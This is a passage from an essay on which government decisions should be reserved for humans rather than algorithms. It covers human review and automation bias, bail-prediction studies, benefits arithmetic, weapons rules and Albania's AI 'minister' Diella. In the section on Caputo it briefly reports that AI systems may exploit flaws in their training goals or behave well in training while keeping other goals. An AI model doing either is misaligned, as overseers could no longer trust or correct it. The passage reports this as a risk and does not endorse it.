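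An official who spends only three minutes on a check will catch few errors, so the check does little to improve results. It also doesn't give the family a person's judgment, if they are owed one. The public may still find a decision fairer because a human was involved, as Chen and colleagues found even for a barely interested judge, but this makes a check without real judgment more misleading.

An office could give its officials fewer cases to review. They might have 30 hours a week for proper reviews, enough for 40 families at 45 minutes each. The office could then stop a payment only after an official had fully reviewed it and leave the other 360 alone, accepting that it will miss some fraud. The public budget would then bear the cost of limited staff instead of families. law.co.il similarly advises organizations to adjust oversight to the impact of a decision, though the choice of which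 cases deserve a full review needs its own justification. The program would still determine which families the officials see, unless they picked some at random.

Alternatively, officials could write down their own opinion before they see the program's. This is the most direct protection against the program's framing, but it saves no time on those cases. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice from an AI when the design made them think first, for example by deciding before they saw the advice, but they liked the most effective designs least. An office could use independent opinions for one case in ten, which would keep officials in practice and show how often the program and a careful person disagree. An opinion isn't very independent, though, if the program selected the documents in the file.

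A more radical reply is to have people control the system instead of reviewing each case. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. Kanfi-Steinitz suggested in the Israeli Supreme Court that authorities should determine whether a system suits the decision before adopting it, and might then keep comparing its results with similar human decisions. Green wanted agencies to prove publicly and in advance that people could provide the promised oversight.

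This kind of control lets people decide whether to use the program but leaves the decision about the family to the program. That may be enough for Huq, who wants a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, but not for a defendant who thinks his judge owes him her own reasons. The power to suspend the program also has to belong to someone who hears about its errors. Colleen Taylor saw what was wrong with Robodebt but could only warn her superiors. And an office that suspends its program needs enough people who can take over the cases immediately.

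## Choosing which decisions to reserve

If an official needs 45 minutes to form her own view of a case, no government can afford enough officials to decide everything, so it has to choose which decisions to reserve for people. Lawyers and researchers have proposed several tests for this, and the tests produce different results, sometimes even for the office that stopped the family's benefit.

### Gravity, coercion and conflicting values

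The gravity of a decision is a surprisingly weak reason to reserve it for a human, though many people would start with decisions that can kill people, imprison them or take their children away. Errors in grave decisions do more harm, so if a machine makes fewer errors than a human, people gain most by using it for those decisions. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. His story is a good reason to distrust the warning system he had, but if the computer had been more reliable than he was, the same stakes would have been a reason to rely on it.

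If an act is irreversible, a person can only have a say over it beforehand. An office can repay a benefit and a court can free a man it wrongly convicted, though neither can give back the months in between, but a missile strike cannot be undone. A right to human intervention afterwards, which is often all that Britain's new data law provides, would be useless in such a case. Irreversibility therefore determines when a person has to act, but does not explain why it has to be a person.

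Another test is whether a decision coerces someone. A state that locks people up or takes their money owes them more than a shop owes its customers, so perhaps a person should decide prison sentences and whether to stop someone's benefits. But this test would also reserve every parking fine to people, and it might leave out the government budget, which coerces people only indirectly.

A test based on conflicts of values fits the budget better, and much of sentencing too. But the father's care also involves such a conflict, and his family may ask a machine to choose if he agrees. The test therefore identifies decisions that no measurement can settle, but it doesn't explain why the public ones need a person to make them.

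### The non-delegable core

Engin and colleagues combine these tests. Zeynep Engin and David Hand had already described a "non-delegable core" of government in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), meaning functions that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, even if AI has the technical ability to perform them. In the 2026 version, a decision belongs to the core if it involves any of the following:

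- fundamental rights
- coercive power
- irreversible consequences
- moral judgment about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance

For these decisions, a human must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding". Supervising from a distance or reviewing the result later isn't enough.

1. Authority is legitimate only if someone bears responsibility for using it, and others can punish, remove or overrule her.
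2. People must be able to trace her authority through an unbroken chain back to those she represents.
3. She must also answer for consequences that nobody could fully foresee, including those for later generations.
4. An algorithm can't bear responsibility, so a chain of authority that ends in an algorithm leads to nobody.
5. Therefore a person must make these decisions, however good the algorithm is.

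Engin and colleagues also argue that as a system improves, officials have less reason to second-guess it and come under more pressure to defer to it. Better machines would therefore make the core harder to protect but no less necessary.

One of the three objections Engin and colleagues answer is that people write the rules a system applies, so its decisions are already human. They reply that nobody can fully specify a core decision beforehand, so the people who wrote the rules did not make it. That is true of decisions that need moral judgment about unforeseen circumstances. But their criteria put every coercive decision in the core, including speeding fines, which are easy to specify beforehand, so either a person must issue every speeding fine or the criteria are too broad.

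Another objection is that a second AI system could check the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of systems without connecting it to a person. The objection they consider strongest is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than an office full of people, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this but reply that improving what the system does doesn't settle who is accountable for it.

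A minister could still answer for decisions made by a program. Engin and colleagues write that a minister in the old system was personally responsible for every decision made under her authority. She can't have seen more than a few of them. If that was enough for accountability in an office of clerks, it is unclear why a person has to be present at each decision once the office uses a program. They could reply that the clerks were also responsible, and that every link in the chain was human. They write that authorization is "structurally a human relationship", but this comes close to assuming what they need to prove.

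The paper also describes an aggregate version of the core, for harms that appear only across many decisions. Removing one post from a social network rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of removals can narrow what a whole country can read. Engin and colleagues ask for an institution that watches the overall pattern and can correct it. This is sensible, and would also help when a benefits office's refusals each look defensible but fall mostly on one group. But the individual decisions could all still be automatic, so the proposal is more a requirement to monitor machines than a way of reserving decisions to people.

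### Routine cases and political choices

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo of Johns Hopkins University sorts decisions by the kind of thinking they need. He thinks American agencies have become so complicated that courts, Congress and the public can no longer follow them. In one of his examples, regulators spent three years changing a single number in an air quality standard, received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. He thinks AI could make government easier to understand, but more for some decisions than for others.

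| Type of decision | Examples | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases, little discretion | Benefits, licenses, permits | Match facts to criteria, flag unusual cases, explain results to applicants |
| Technical rules based on complex evidence | Air quality standards, drug approvals | Summarize and translate the evidence so that others can check the experts |
| Choices between values | Privacy against security, cleaner air against lost production | Set out the options and who gains or loses, without choosing |

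Caputo's main fear about value choices is "values laundering", or hiding a political choice behind the apparent neutrality of a machine. For example, someone has to decide how many honest families a fraud program may flag for each cheat it finds. If a minister sets that limit and then tells the flagged families that the computer selected them, she has laundered her choice. Caputo would require agencies to record how they set such limits and what they traded off. He also notes that ministers can launder values through scientific advisers, so the practice is older than AI.

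Caputo disagrees most clearly with Engin and colleagues about benefits. He puts decisions on benefits in the category where AI can help most, while they name "a single welfare determination" as an example of the core. Caputo is more convincing where the office compares an income with a limit. But one of his examples is whether an applicant's medical condition meets the legal definition of disability, and doctors and tribunals often argue about that. A large number of cases doesn't mean each one is easy. An office would do better to sort its cases one by one than to treat "benefits" as a single type.

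They also disagree about what happens as machines improve. Caputo points out that human officials have careers, political opinions and friends, which can pull them away from what the law requires. Much official paperwork exists to detect when this happens. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, shapes a system's objectives more directly than salaries and promotions shape an official's. Caputo argues that government could drop some of the paperwork if researchers could verify those objectives and inspect how the system reasons, and that truly aligning AI to the public good would make oversight of its decisions "less necessary".

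He calls this speculative and lists reasons it might fail. Systems can exploit flaws in the goals trainers give them, or behave well in training while keeping other goals. Some procedures would also still be needed because their purpose is to let people take part. In an earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), he warned that people may not be able to tell whether an AI system's decisions serve their interests.

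Even if the technology succeeded, someone would have to decide what the system should be aligned to. A system that rules on benefit claims could be aligned to the statute, but there is no agreed public good on which to train a system that sets the budget. Choosing one version of the public good and calling the system aligned would be values laundering on a very large scale. Caputo's hope is therefore reasonable for the kinds of decision where he already wanted machines to help, but it gives little reason to hand the others over to them.

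### What judges cost in New York

Reserving a decision for people does harm if they decide worse than a machine would. The best-known attempt to measure that harm concerns bail. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published a study of several hundred thousand such decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider whether the defendant would come back to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and then simulated what would have happened if the program had chosen whom to jail.

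If the program had jailed as many people as the judges did, up to 24.7 percent fewer defendants would have failed to appear in court. Or it could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without raising the rate of failure to appear. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the program placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. On these figures, keeping the decision with judges sent tens of thousands of people to jail who could have awaited trial at home.

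The figures are hard to verify because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The researchers had to estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They also acknowledged that judges may care about things the program ignored, such as whether a defendant would lose his job. Other researchers objected to risk scores in general because the programs that produce them are trained on arrest records, which partly reflect where the police choose to patrol.

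Later evidence from courts was much less impressive than the simulation. Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, they released slightly more people at first and then gradually returned to their old habits. In 2023 Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported that about 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the rest did better. This is evidence for letting only some judges overrule the algorithm.

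The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that had promoted risk scores, withdrew its support in 2020, and California's voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk scores. New York's legislature ended cash bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies from January 2020, though it later gave judges some discretion back. For many defendants, the law now required release, so neither a judge nor a program had to decide.

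The two headline figures are alternatives, and the program couldn't choose between them. A city can use better predictions to reduce missed court dates, jail fewer people, or do some of each. A legislature can settle that conflict of values openly, even if software then handles the individual predictions.

### A person for refusals only

A government might reserve for officials only the decisions that go against someone. In an invented example, an office receives 10,000 claims for child benefit, of which 9,000 are valid. Officials wrongly refuse 6 percent of valid claims, while a machine wrongly refuses 3 percent. Both wrongly grant 10 percent of invalid claims.

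| Arrangement | Cases for a person | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims granted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 10,000 | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| The machine decides everything | 0 | 270 | 100 | 370 |
| The machine may grant, and a person decides afresh on each proposed refusal | 1,170 | about 16 | 190 | about 206 |
| The same, but the person always agrees with the machine | 1,170 | 270 | 100 | 370 |

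If people decide everything, 270 more families with valid claims lose their money than if the machine decides everything.

Reserving only refusals for officials looks far better. The machine marks 1,170 claims for refusal, of which 270 are valid and 900 are invalid. If officials decide these from scratch, they wrongly refuse about 16 of the valid claims and wrongly grant 90 of the invalid ones. The machine also grants 100 invalid claims that no official sees. At 45 minutes a case, the officials need about 880 hours instead of 7,500.

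This result assumes that the officials' mistakes are independent of the machine's. But a claim that the machine gets wrong may also be hard for a person to judge, perhaps because a document is missing. If officials repeated half of the machine's wrong refusals, about 325 errors would remain. If automation bias led them to approve every refusal, all 370 errors would remain, even though the office had paid them to review 1,170 cases.

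A second machine with the same error rates as the first, and as independent of it as the officials are, would leave about 198 errors, so the improvement also doesn't come from the officials being human. But people may be the more useful check for now, because two programs trained on the same records would probably share more mistakes than a program and a person do.

Officials also turn some correct refusals into wrong grants, which nearly doubles the number of invalid claims the office pays. But about 254 more families get money they are entitled to, which is a good exchange unless one wrong payment is almost three times as bad as one wrong refusal. Wrong payments can also harm the families who receive them, because the office may later ask for the money back. That is another decision against the family, and a person should have to make it too.

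The arrangement works because everyone knows which answer hurts the claimant. In many other decisions, a yes to one person is a no to someone else. Money budgeted for a hospital can't go to a school, and a court that gives one parent custody takes it from the other. Releasing a defendant on bail is good for him, but his neighbors may object. A rule that reserves only refusals gives a government no guidance in such cases.

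### Rules that already exist

Governments have already reserved, or tried to reserve, some decisions for people. According to recital 61, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Courts can use a recital to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a ban by itself. The Act's articles instead treat AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, so the postponed oversight duties will cover it.

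The decision to use nuclear weapons is the clearest example of an irreversible one. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over it. Their statement had no treaty or inspectors behind it, and it covered only the decision itself. A president with a few minutes to respond to a computer's warning would formally be in control, but he might know little beyond what the computer provided.

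Countries have had more trouble agreeing about other weapons. Talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The talks work by consensus, so any one of the 128 member states can block a decision.

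The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This would reserve the decision to attack people to humans more strictly than decisions such as shooting down an incoming missile, which a human may be too slow to make.

California has applied the idea to private employers. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, saying it was too broad. In September 2026 he signed a law that reserves dismissal decisions for people. Walzer's point about Pullman's company town explains this rule better than arguments about acting in the citizens' name. An employer doesn't exercise public authority when it fires someone, but it can have nearly as much power over a family's life as a government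 office does.

No single test explains all these rules. The nuclear statement and the weapons talks cover irreversible decisions, the rules on judging cover coercive ones, and the rules on dismissal cover ones with serious consequences. Military advantage also seems to matter. Neither president gave up much by promising to keep the nuclear decision for himself, whereas keeping drones under human control might slow them enough to lose a battle. None of the rules mentions budgets, perhaps because constitutions already leave those to parliaments, whose members are people. But a parliament could pass whatever budget a machine wrote without violating its constitution.

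### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems to have handed decisions to a machine rather than reserve them to people. In January 2025 its government launched Diella, a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) recounts that in September of that year a presidential decree allowed Prime Minister Edi Rama to create a virtual ministry, and he appointed Diella to oversee public procurement and fight corruption. It was the first AI system in the world to hold a cabinet-level post. In a recorded video shown to parliament, its avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said it had no ambitions or personal interests.

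In practice, Diella had little to decide. A year later, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reported that Diella had no staff or budget of its own, and that nobody had been named legally responsible for its decisions. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications. The economy minister wants AI in procurement by autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

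The plan has also become more conventional. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the Albanian government says that technology will support every stage of a tender but people will still make the decisions. Diella is supposed to oversee the specifications, spending limits and evaluation of bids, and to assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers. A second system, Gjoni, will join it, and Rama now promises that anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand (Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*). Officials in Albania have kept the decisions although the machine has the title, which is the opposite of what people worry about elsewhere.

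By most of the tests, evaluating bids is a fairly good job for a machine. The decision sends nobody to prison, the criteria can be published in advance, and a losing company can challenge the result. Calling Diella a minister is harder to defend, because a minister is someone parliament can question and dismiss, and dismissing Diella would achieve little. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for anything Diella decides.

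There is also a problem with the anti-corruption argument. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, which developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. ABC Color says there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this. But if Diella one day ranks the bids, a company that wants to cheat will only need to bribe the few people who maintain the software, rather than officials across the government.
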